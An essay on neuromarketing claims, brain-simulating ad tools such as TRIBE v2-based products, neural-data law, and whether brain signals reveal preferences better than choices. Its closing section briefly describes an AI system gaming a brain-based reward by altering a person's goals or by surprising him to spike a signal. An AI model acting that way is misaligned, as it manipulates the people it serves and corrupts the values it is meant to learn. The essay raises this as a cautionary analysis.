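Journalists and marketers began to talk about a "buy button", a place in the brain that makes people buy when an advert activates it. If one existed, activity there should predict purchases almost perfectly, but in Knutson's shopping experiment, activity in the nucleus accumbens accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in purchases.

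Simone Kühn and colleagues used the phrase "buy buttons" in the title of their 2016 study of chocolate advertisements. They compared their forecast from brain activity with sales in a real supermarket, which is a much better test than asking people what they might buy. But they tested only six advertisements, and having thousands of customers doesn't make up for that, even if it can make the sales figure for each advertisement precise.

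### Testing the companies against each other

In 2010 the Advertising Research Foundation gave eight companies the same eight commercials. Each company tested them and reported the results as it usually would, and academic experts then reviewed the methods.

The reviewers found many of the problems that affect academic studies, and some that secrecy made worse. Most companies tested fewer than 100 people, sometimes as few as 20. Some defended these small samples by saying that people's brains respond more similarly than is often assumed. The reviewers doubted this, and the crowdfunding data support them, since only about 2% of the variation in one volunteer's NAcc response was common to the group. Several companies combined measures into a single score without validating or even explaining the formula. Some also withheld details from reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

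Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015) later analysed the results in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* and concluded that there was "no common truth" among the companies. According to a summary by the Advertising Research Foundation, the methods gave different results, and the companies had disclosed too little for anyone to work out why. Three of the five authors had been on the project's senior review panel. The foundation also notes that the authors included owners of neuromarketing companies, who may have had a commercial interest in criticising rivals but also had one in the industry's reputation.

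The companies may have disagreed partly because they tested different people in different places. Stipp and Woodard also report that many apparent contradictions arose because companies used the same word for different measurements. One company might measure "engagement" from brain waves and another from sweating. Both scores could then be accurate, but an advertiser would still have no way of knowing which to use.

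The project also wasn't designed to test which companies could predict sales. Eight commercials would have been too few for that anyway, because a company's scores would have needed a correlation of at least about 0.71 with sales to be statistically significant. Varan and colleagues, quoted by the marketing news service WARC, proposed that companies allow independent tests of their measures and compete on the quality of their data, as pollsters do.

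Independent tests matter because companies can choose which successes to publicise. The companies in the project told reviewers that their conclusions correlated well with their clients' results. But if each of the eight had picked the most effective commercial at random, there would have been a 66% chance that at least one picked correctly, and that company could have advertised its success as a case study. To rule this out, companies would have to register their forecasts before the sales figures came in and then publish all of them, including the failures.

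### What the industry gets right

Neuromarketers' best reply to the neuroscientists is that a forecast can be useful even if the psychological explanation for it is wrong. An advertiser choosing between two commercials needs to know which will sell more, not whether activity in the ventral striatum reflects desire or surprise. Research on neuroforecasting gives this reply some support. In the pooled analysis of 16 fMRI datasets, activity associated with emotion predicted how well messages worked in large audiences, but not how well they worked in the people scanned, according to Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Knows a Viral Message Before You Do*.

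This reply applies only to companies that sell forecasts and have tested them on new commercials. It doesn't cover Lindstrom or Iacoboni, whose articles consisted of psychological stories, or the many companies that offer to explain why a commercial failed. If viewers' EEG changes when a dog appears, the client may want to know whether to keep the dog, and the answer depends on what the change means. The reviewers also warned against trusting EEG's timing too far in such cases. The equipment can time a signal to the millisecond, but a viewer may be reacting to the previous scene or anticipating the next one.

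Richard Silberstein of Neuro-Insight, one of the eight companies, proposed a stricter standard than most critics did. He argued that a method should be scientifically valid and reveal something that existing research can't, and that this information should make advertising meaningfully more effective. In the comparison by Venkatraman and colleagues, most of the methods had no detectable benefit beyond survey data.

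The industry can also fairly complain of a double standard because, as Stipp and Woodard point out, traditional advertising research often lacks good validation too. They recommend using brain measures alongside traditional research, mainly to generate ideas early in the creative process. This is sensible if the client then tests the ideas in another way. But *Neuromarketing Bats 1 for 6, Still Wins*, an article on the industry blog Neuroscience Marketing, calls the project's conclusion a vague affirmation, and the report does end by urging advertisers to "do something" despite the unanswered questions.

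In their 2010 article *Neuromarketing*, Dan Ariely and Gregory Berns doubted that brain imaging would soon be cheaper than other market research, but thought it might provide information that people can't or won't express. They thought it was most promising before a product's release, while the product is still an idea and the company can change it cheaply. The German supermarket study gives this view some support, because brain data improved forecasts most for innovative products. However, designers usually have to choose between similar versions of a product, and Hakim's team couldn't distinguish the products that people ranked third and fourth.

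### Brain scores without brains

Since 2025, companies have been able to sell brain scores without scanning anyone, by using AI models that predict brain activity from what a person sees and hears. These are called encoding models, and they work in the opposite direction to decoders. The best known is TRIBE v2, developed at Meta and described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). Existing AI models first turn a video's images, sound and words into lists of numbers, which TRIBE v2 combines to predict the fMRI signal at thousands of points in the brain.

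The team used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, training the model mainly on 25 of them and testing it on the other 695. In the dataset with the clearest scans, the model's predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for a typical individual's scan. The model also reproduced well-known findings, such as the location of the area that responds to faces.

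The model built by D'Ascoli and colleagues is impressive as neuroscience, but it isn't evidence about sales. They tested its predictions against brain scans, not choices, and acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer that doesn't produce behaviour. Its accuracy was also two to three times lower in regions deep in the brain than in the cortex.

Developers soon built marketing tools on it. NeuroPeer offers "fMRI-grade" attention scores for any linked video in about seven minutes. Metehan, in *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model into a free SEO tool*, describes a program that ranks possible web page titles by how many people it predicts will click on them. Other developers are more cautious. The maker of a "virality score" on Replicate, a site that hosts AI models, calls it a heuristic, not a scientific measurement, and the developer of *Ad Brain Scorer* tells users its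 scores are not actual brain measurements.

NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* cites as validation that an earlier version of TRIBE won a brain-prediction contest with 263 entrants and that the model located brain regions for faces, places and grammar. These results support NeuroPeer's claim that the software can estimate a brain response, but not its claim that the estimate predicts what viewers will do. NeuroPeer also says that its "Hook Score" measures activity in the nucleus accumbens, but the simulation it advertises covers 20,484 points on the cortex, which does not include the accumbens.

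Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain responses track what viewers replay. They ran the first minute of 48 YouTube videos through TRIBE, calculated the overall strength of the predicted brain response in each second, and compared it with YouTube's record of which moments people replay most. They removed gradual trends within each video because viewers often replay openings regardless of their content.

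| Signal | Average correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| Predicted brain response | 0.058 |
| Predicted response in the vmPFC and nearby cortex | 0.088 |
| Loudness of the soundtrack | 0.040 |
| Amount of movement on the screen | −0.061 |

The predicted brain response was not significantly better than zero or than loudness. It also did not identify which videos had more views or likes.

Sahu and Pandey then trained a decoder to predict replays from the simulated brain activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays on videos left out of training, but so did those of a model that ignored the brain activity and always predicted the average replay pattern of the training videos. With stricter removal of trends, the decoder's predictions matched the right video no better than the wrong ones (0.14 against 0.15). A seller who stopped at the first result could have advertised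 the tool as accurate and cited a cross-validated score as evidence.

The study doesn't show that all such tools are useless. All the videos were already popular, replaying a moment isn't the same as liking it, and the version the researchers used left out the accumbens. Also, 48 videos were too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.1. But the sellers claim that the scores work, so it is up to them to provide a better test.

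Simulated responses are also limited because they are calculated entirely from the video, and more scanning data won't change that. A real scan can record a reaction that nobody could have predicted from the video, but a simulated response can't show anything about the particular audience. It could still be useful if the brain model organised the video's features in a way that made sales easier to predict. The obvious alternative is a model trained directly on the same features and past sales, without simulating a brain. In Sahu and Pandey's data, the visual features that went into TRIBE weakly predicted which moments people would replay, but TRIBE's simulated brain activity did not.

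Researchers use simulations more modestly, to try out an experiment before paying for a scanner. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared TRIBE v2's predictions with the results of an earlier experiment on coloured visualizations. The model got the direction of the difference right in seven of nine brain areas. Guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time if the areas were independent. Jean-Rémi King, who worked on TRIBE v2, and other researchers told IBM Think that the model's predictions still need experimental testing.

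### Privacy law and advertising law

Recent rules on brain data mostly concern privacy. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and require informed consent.

Some American states have gone further and added neural data to their privacy laws, starting with Colorado and California in 2024, then Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Their definitions differ. California's covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, so it may include skin conductance as well as EEG. It excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data, so it probably doesn't cover the coding of facial expressions. Colorado's applies only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify people. These provisions hardly affect a tool that simulates an average brain,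 because it collects no neural data from anyone.

Privacy laws also don't require a measurement to be accurate. A company could obtain full consent, store its EEG recordings securely and still sell its clients worthless scores. Advertising law is more relevant to that problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and a company that says tests prove its claim must have those tests.

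The FTC has already applied this rule to a company selling an AI model's predictions. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the detector on academic writing and that it was only 53% accurate on general text. A neuromarketing company that trained a decoder on snacks and sold it for testing car commercials would be open to the same complaint. A company that advertises predicted click rates would likewise need to have compared its predictions with actual clicks. Evidence that its model can find the brain's face area would not be enough.

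## Could a brain readout be better evidence of preference than choices?

Researchers train brain decoders on people's choices, ratings or bids, and then test them against the same kinds of measure. If a decoder predicts that a man in a café will order the sandwich and he orders the soup, they count the prediction as wrong, even if he would have enjoyed the sandwich more. This leaves no separate way to check whether a scan reveals what a person wants better than that person's choices do, and it is hard to see how a decoder could correct the choices that researchers use to test it.

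Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, argues that brain regions are "not etched with functional labels", so researchers treat activity as a sign of pleasure only because people consistently choose the things that produce it, or say they feel good while it occurs. Agreement between brain measures, bodily measures and self-reports shows only that they have something in common. Bernheim imagines a person who picks A over B however and whenever the choice comes up, while a brain measure clearly indicates a preference for B. He would trust the choice and assume that the brain measure had failed to capture something the person cared about.

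A brain measure that is first checked against people's choices could still become better evidence of preference than those choices. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of hot and cold. We came to trust them more than touch because they agreed with one another and predicted things touch could not, such as when water would boil. We could come to trust a brain measure if it predicted what people would choose after thinking again better than their original choice did. Whether that is likely depends on the kind of mistake the measure has to correct.

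### When the errors are random

A decoder can correct random slips even when the choices it was trained on contain them. Suppose the man picks the snack he prefers 90% of the time and slips the other 10%. The slips follow no pattern, so they mostly cancel out over hundreds of training choices. A perfect decoder would identify the snack he prefers every time, including when he slips, but researchers who score it against his choices would record its accuracy as 90%.

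Real decoders are much worse. If a decoder identified his true preference 65% of the time and its errors were independent of his, it would match his choices 62% of the time, which is about what the fMRI experiments achieved. When the decoder and his choice disagreed, the choice would be right 83% of the time. The decoder would sometimes catch a mistaken choice, but anyone who used it to overrule him would usually be wrong.

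A better use of the scan is to combine it with the choice. Treat the value of soup to the man as an unknown number with a variance of 1, and treat his choice and his brain signal as two noisy measurements of it. (A choice shows only which option won, so it is less informative than a number. A bid is closer to what the calculation assumes.) If the errors are independent, the uncertainty that remains is

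remaining variance = 1 / (1 + 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + …)

where each *n* is the noise variance of one measurement. Here are the results for noise variances of 0.2 for a choice and 9 for a scan, which are only illustrative.

| Evidence | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One scan | 0.900 |
| One choice | 0.167 |
| One choice and one scan | 0.164 |
| Two choices | 0.091 |

Adding a scan to a choice barely reduces the uncertainty about a preference, while adding a second choice nearly halves it. It would take 45 scans to match one choice. Webb's team estimated a smaller gap, with the scan's measurement error about 22 times as large as the noise in choosing, but using that ratio only lowers the uncertainty left after one choice and one scan from 0.164 to 0.161.

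The scan compares better with a second choice if the man makes the same mistake both times, for example by favouring the first item on the menu. Even then, the scan in the table would be better evidence than a second choice only if about 96% of the noise variance in his choices carried over from one to the next. Printing the menu in a different order would probably help more than either.

### When the errors are systematic

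Some errors persist even when the menu changes. If a man's brain readouts keep indicating that he prefers the sandwich, but he keeps ordering soup, more data will confirm the disagreement without showing whether the readouts or his orders better reflect his values. Calling his order a mistake assumes that the readouts do.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply the assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner covers how well or badly the person pursues what they want. The observer in their model already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, but still can't work out the reward function, because every possible reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Here are three accounts of a man who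 always orders soup instead of a sandwich.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Soup is better |
| Picks the worst option | The sandwich is better |
| Orders soup regardless of its value | Anything at all |

Scientists usually reject silly theories by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the theory that the man picks the worst option is about as simple as the theory that he picks the best, since its program needs only two extra minus signs. The theory that he orders soup regardless is close to the simplest possible, because its program needs to contain only his behaviour.

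Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that a realistic account of a person is longer. It has to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, favoring simpler accounts leads away from the true one. An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner also can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible assistant.

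People still judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Their result therefore doesn't rule out learning what someone values, but a value learner has to start with some assumptions of this kind.

### What looking inside adds

A brain recording is evidence about the planner, so it could rule out some of these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one particular pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. She matches his bet so that they compare hands. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that she will win. If she wants Bob, she may expect to lose because he seems confident, and hope that losing will flatter him.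 Wanting to win the hand and wanting to lose it would both lead her to match the bet.

If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could settle the matter. It might show that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if that chance is above half, or that she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if it is below half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and neurons aren't labelled with what they represent.

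The post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does, white-box knowledge covers the workings that produce this behavior, and structured white-box knowledge also covers what each part means. A perfect brain scanner would provide white-box knowledge, but even a complete wiring diagram of the man's brain would not determine which parts to label "beliefs" and which to label "preferences".

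Neural data can therefore narrow down how a person makes decisions, but they don't identify what the person values. If recordings showed that the man had settled on soup before he opened the menu, they would rule out the theory that he compares all the dishes each day. If a signal in his vmPFC rose whenever he was about to order something, that would rule out theories that can't account for such a signal. But the signal could be desire, if he picks what he likes, or dread, if he picks what he dreads. The second theory is absurd because of what we know about people, not because of anything in the recording.

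The post proposes writing such knowledge down, for instance that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. With enough of these assumptions, perhaps only one part of the brain could sensibly count as the man's preferences. Brain data would then be much more useful, because assumptions about how fast something changes or what it responds to are easier to apply to a recording than to a list of orders.

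One reader of the post argued that simplicity might work after all, since hockey teams switch ends between periods and it is shorter to describe a team as trying to score than to list its movements in each period separately. Someone replied that people find this division natural because they already think in terms of goals, and that only experiments can show whether a machine would find it too. Another reader wondered whether preferences might be something onlookers calculate from the whole agent rather than a part of it. If so, no scanner could find a brain region or pattern that contains them.

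### The economists' argument

Economists have debated a similar question for two decades. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that first circulated in 2005, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued against using brain data in economics. In their view, if a finding about the brain inspires a theory that makes new predictions about choices, economists can test the theory on choices alone, and they have no use for a theory that makes no such predictions.

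In *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives an example from finance of how data other than choices could help. Share returns are slightly predictable over the long run, either because investors' appetite for risk changes or because their expectations are irrational. Prices alone can't distinguish these explanations, since they depend on both risk appetite and expectations. A survey of investors' expectations might, and if it also helped to predict prices, one could make money from it. Smith saw no reason in principle to treat a brain scan differently, but he could think of hardly any successful contributions from neuroscience to economics by 2015.

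Gul and Pesendorfer have a good point about predicting demand, but a value learner has a different goal. Two theories that predict the same orders can differ on whether the man would be glad if someone changed his lunch. The café's accountant has no use for that difference, but an assistant that chooses for him needs to know it.

They also objected to using brain data to decide what is good for people, calling it "social activism" because it amounts to telling someone to want something else. Smith replied that judging people's welfare by their choices is a moral decision too. He is right, but people can change their choices, and they may have no way to object to a judgment based on their brain signals.

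Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) made the best-known case for brain data in *Neuroeconomics*. In 1871 the economist William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and economists later built their theory on choices partly to avoid the problem. Camerer and colleagues wrote that neuroscience was now beginning to allow "direct measurement of thoughts and feelings", but the BOLD signal is too indirect for that description. They also argued that much of the brain's work is automatic and unconscious, so people's explanations of their choices deserve suspicion. This is a reason to distrust the man's explanation of why he ordered soup, but a weaker reason to distrust the order itself, which the automatic processes helped to produce.

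Others took positions in between. Econlib (2006) argued that neuroscience can't contradict basic economics but might fill in details, such as whether people value money for its own sake. *Foundations of Neuroeconomics* suggested that brain data might measure "covert preferences" that are hard to infer from behaviour. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* pointed out that a value estimated from choices also depends on the researcher's model, and recommended treating behavioural and neural measures as complementary.

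Bernheim shared many of the sceptics' concerns but was more hopeful. He mocked one common argument for the field, that brain activity during a decision can predict the choice, by comparing it to a graduate student predicting which shoppers will buy milk by seeing whether they reach for the carton. Both predictions rely on observing a choice that is already under way. Bernheim saw more promise in using brain data to decide which choices to trust, and to predict choices that nobody can observe.

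### Treating a brain signal like a choice

Revealed preference theory begins with a test. If a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, an economist can describe them as maximising something, without assuming in advance what that is. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean devised a similar test for reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards people get and the rewards they expected. Dopamine neurons seem to signal these differences. Caplin and Dean worked out what must be true of any such signal, whatever the person values, when people win prizes in lotteries:

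- If one prize produces a stronger response than another in one lottery, it does so in every lottery that offers both.
- If a prize produces a stronger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries offer.
- All fully expected prizes produce the same response.

In experiments they published with Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher in 2010, activity in the nucleus accumbens met the conditions, but activity in the anterior insula did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the test could have ruled out the accumbens whatever values the researchers assigned to the prizes. But the third condition is a problem for anyone who wants to read preferences from this activity, because it requires the same response to every fully expected prize. A man who gets his favourite soup every day, exactly as he expects, should show no more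 response than a man who expects and gets a soup he barely likes.

Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, propose to go further and infer preferences from the signal. A large response means that the prize was valuable, unexpected or both. If a person has a probability *p* of winning a prize worth *v*, and otherwise gets nothing, the prediction error on winning is

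(1 − *p*) × *v*

A signal of 25 could therefore come from winning a prize worth 50 with a 50% chance, or a prize worth 100 with a 75% chance. To find the prize's value, researchers need to know what the person believed, so Bucher and colleagues designed an experiment to measure beliefs as they change. A wheel of fortune gradually reveals the chance of winning $50 or $25. At a random moment, people state what chance of winning $50 would be just as good as the gamble in front of them.

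In a pilot with 55 people and no scanner, the answers closely followed the odds but were slightly pessimistic when the odds were unclear. The brain-imaging part, under way in 2022, was meant to check whether preferences inferred from the ventral striatum agree with those inferred from behaviour. Agreement would support the method, but disagreement would again raise the question of which to believe.

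Researchers have also used fMRI to choose between theories of how people value gambles. Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing models at the neural level*, scanned people choosing between gambles and compared three such theories. In expected utility theory, people weight the worth of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, they may also distort the probabilities. In the third theory, they value a gamble by its average payout, the spread of the payouts and how lopsided they are. The theories correctly predicted 68%, 74% and 72% of choices respectively, and any two of them made the same prediction at least 79% of the time, so choices alone could not easily distinguish them.

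The choices alone favoured prospect theory. Prospect theory also fitted brain activity best in the striatum and part of the parietal cortex, but the third theory fitted best in the vmPFC and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. No theory was clearly best in the insula. These results provide information about the planner that the choices did not. But they don't show which region's version of value is the person's own, and the theories ranked the gambles so similarly that knowing this would seldom change which gamble a helper should pick.

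### Getting more from choices

Researchers can also improve the evidence by inferring new preferences from past choices. If a man has picked soup over salad and salad over pizza, they can guess that he would pick soup over pizza without asking or scanning him.

In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues tested this kind of inference on data from the hippocampus study, in which 30 people bid on 60 snacks and then each made 210 choices between pairs of them. Each snack appeared in seven choices. People picked the snack they had bid more for in only 64% of trials.

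That is far below the 85% agreement between ratings and choices in Smith's snack experiment. The pairs may have differed in difficulty, but Smith's volunteers also rated the snacks after choosing, and choosing something tends to raise its rating. *Choice-Induced Preference Change under a Sequential Sampling Model Framework* proposes an explanation for this effect. The gap between brain activity and what people say beforehand may therefore be smaller than Smith's 61% and 85% suggest.

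Zylberberg and colleagues predicted each choice from the person's other choices, leaving out any repeat of the same pair. These predictions were better than the ones based on bids for 26 of the 30 people. The method does not guarantee this result, because bids predicted better when the researchers simulated people whose bids were their true values. However, the "other choices" included later ones, which an assistant predicting a future choice would not have.

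Preferences also changed during the session. Sixty of the pairs appeared twice, and people were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials had passed between the two appearances. Zylberberg and colleagues modelled this by raising a snack's value each time a person chose it and lowering it each time they rejected it. The best-fitting change averaged 18 cents, on a scale from $0 to $3. Once the model included these updated values, the original bids added no detectable information.

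Some of this updating could correct bids that were wrong from the start, but that would not explain why repeated choices became less consistent over time. One reviewer of the article noted that it shows only that a value measured once soon goes out of date, not that stated values are worse than other measures. Asking people to state their values again might also have worked.

The updated values also explained vmPFC activity better than the bids did, so the scans helped check a theory that came from choices. The changing values are also a problem for decoders, because a decoder trained on one session's bids would learn to predict values that had already begun to shift by the end of that session.

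Drift in the man's preferences weakens the earlier argument for a second choice over a scan, but the argument still holds. If his preferences change enough between two choices to add 0.1 to the noise variance of the older one, the remaining variance rises from 0.091 to 0.107, still well below the 0.164 from a choice and a scan. A larger worry is that choosing may itself change what he wants. A value learner that keeps offering him choices would then be shaping the preferences it is meant to learn.

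### Where a scan could win

A brain scan is most likely to be better evidence of preference than choices when a person can't make choices that others can observe. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues reported that a man who appeared to be in a vegetative state had answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. For someone in his position, a scan may be the only evidence. But he was deliberately using the scanner to communicate, so his answers are closer to ordinary reports than to a preference that researchers infer from his brain's response to a picture of food.

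We also have no record of choices for new products or goods that nobody sells. Bernheim hoped that scans could supply "synthetic" choices for them. Scans might even show what a person would choose from many different menus at one moment, whereas ordinary observation shows only one choice. But as in the coastline example, a decoder trained on familiar goods may fail on new ones. Bernheim compares the brain to a computer program for which we have only some of the subroutines. A new kind of decision may use a subroutine we have never seen, so a partial model of the brain could fail more badly than a simple model of behaviour.

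A brain readout could also be better evidence when people have a strategic reason to misstate their preferences. In the experiment where a scan of doubtful accuracy gave people an incentive to answer honestly, the scan was useful because it was hard to fake. It had to be better evidence than a dishonest answer, but not necessarily better than an honest one.

Detecting lapses of attention seems to me a more promising use of brain data than any of these, because it doesn't require decoding value from the scan.

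Bernheim imagines someone who picks A when an experimenter describes the options aloud and B when part of the description is in writing. We would trust the first choice if the room was dark, or if a scan showed damage to the person's visual system. Either would be evidence that the person missed the written part, and nobody would have to decide what the person should want.

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel applied this idea to addiction in 2004. Part of the brain uses surprises to learn to forecast rewards, and addictive drugs trigger the surprise signal directly. Each dose registers as better than expected, so the forecast keeps rising. A recovering alcoholic might drink whenever he is with friends who drink, but at other times gladly commit to not drinking. Bernheim and Rangel trust the choice to commit, because the choice to drink is based on an inflated forecast.

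This argument relies on how brains work in general, so it doesn't require an accurate scan of this particular man. But it assumes that the signal is a mistaken forecast and not a strong desire. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own models, temptation is part of what a person prefers.

Catching one person's lapses in real time would be harder. Suppose that 10% of the café man's orders are lapses, and that a detector flags 70% of the lapses and 20% of his careful orders. Only 28% of the flagged orders would be lapses, so an assistant that overruled them all would do more harm than good. It could reasonably ask "Are you sure?" instead, since asking does little harm when the detector is wrong. An eye tracker that showed he had never looked at the sandwich might detect a lapse as well as a scanner.

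### Training machines on brain signals

Engineers have already used brain signals to teach machines, mostly with error-related potentials, which are changes in the EEG shortly after a person notices a mistake, including a machine's mistake. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had people watch a device move towards a target. A decoder used the EEG to label each movement right or wrong, and the device learned from these labels how to reach the target. The method worked with three devices, including a robot arm.

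More recent work connects the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of an AI system's behaviour serve as its reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used decoded error signals as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained on a detailed reward that engineers wrote by hand.

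Santaniello and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance*, shone light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 25 people during tasks involving a robot and two simple games. Decoders used the recordings to classify how well the AI agent was performing, scoring 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. The measure accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect decoder would score 100%.

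An agent can still learn from weak signals like these because it can collect many of them. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 25 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. Systematic errors don't average out. Error signals respond to surprise as well as to mistakes, so a robot that found a better but unfamiliar route might get the same feedback as one that made a mistake, and over many trials it would learn to do what its user expects.

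These experiments also avoided the hard part of learning values, which is finding out what people want. The researchers decided what counted as good performance, such as reaching the target, and the decoder learned to detect whether people had noticed a departure from it. For tasks like these, people could instead press a button marked "wrong". EEG is faster and takes less effort, which could matter to someone who supervises a robot all day or can't press a button.

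*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes, among other things, training AI systems on brain data and working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities it adjusts itself to reduce. These would give a value learner a lot of information about the planner. But a person doesn't necessarily want what their brain learns from. For example, a smoker's brain may learn from every cigarette even though the smoker wants to stop.

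A system that acts on a brain signal also has an incentive to change it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to maximise a person's reward can sometimes score higher by altering the person to pursue a goal that is easier to satisfy. Bernheim imagines a more extreme case, in which a malevolent authority secretly connects everyone to machines that reproduce the brain activity of a happy life. By a purely neural measure, those people would be doing very well. An assistant rewarded for activity in the man's nucleus accumbens could increase its reward just by bringing him a different lunch every day without warning, since a soup he expects produces no prediction error, however much he likes it.
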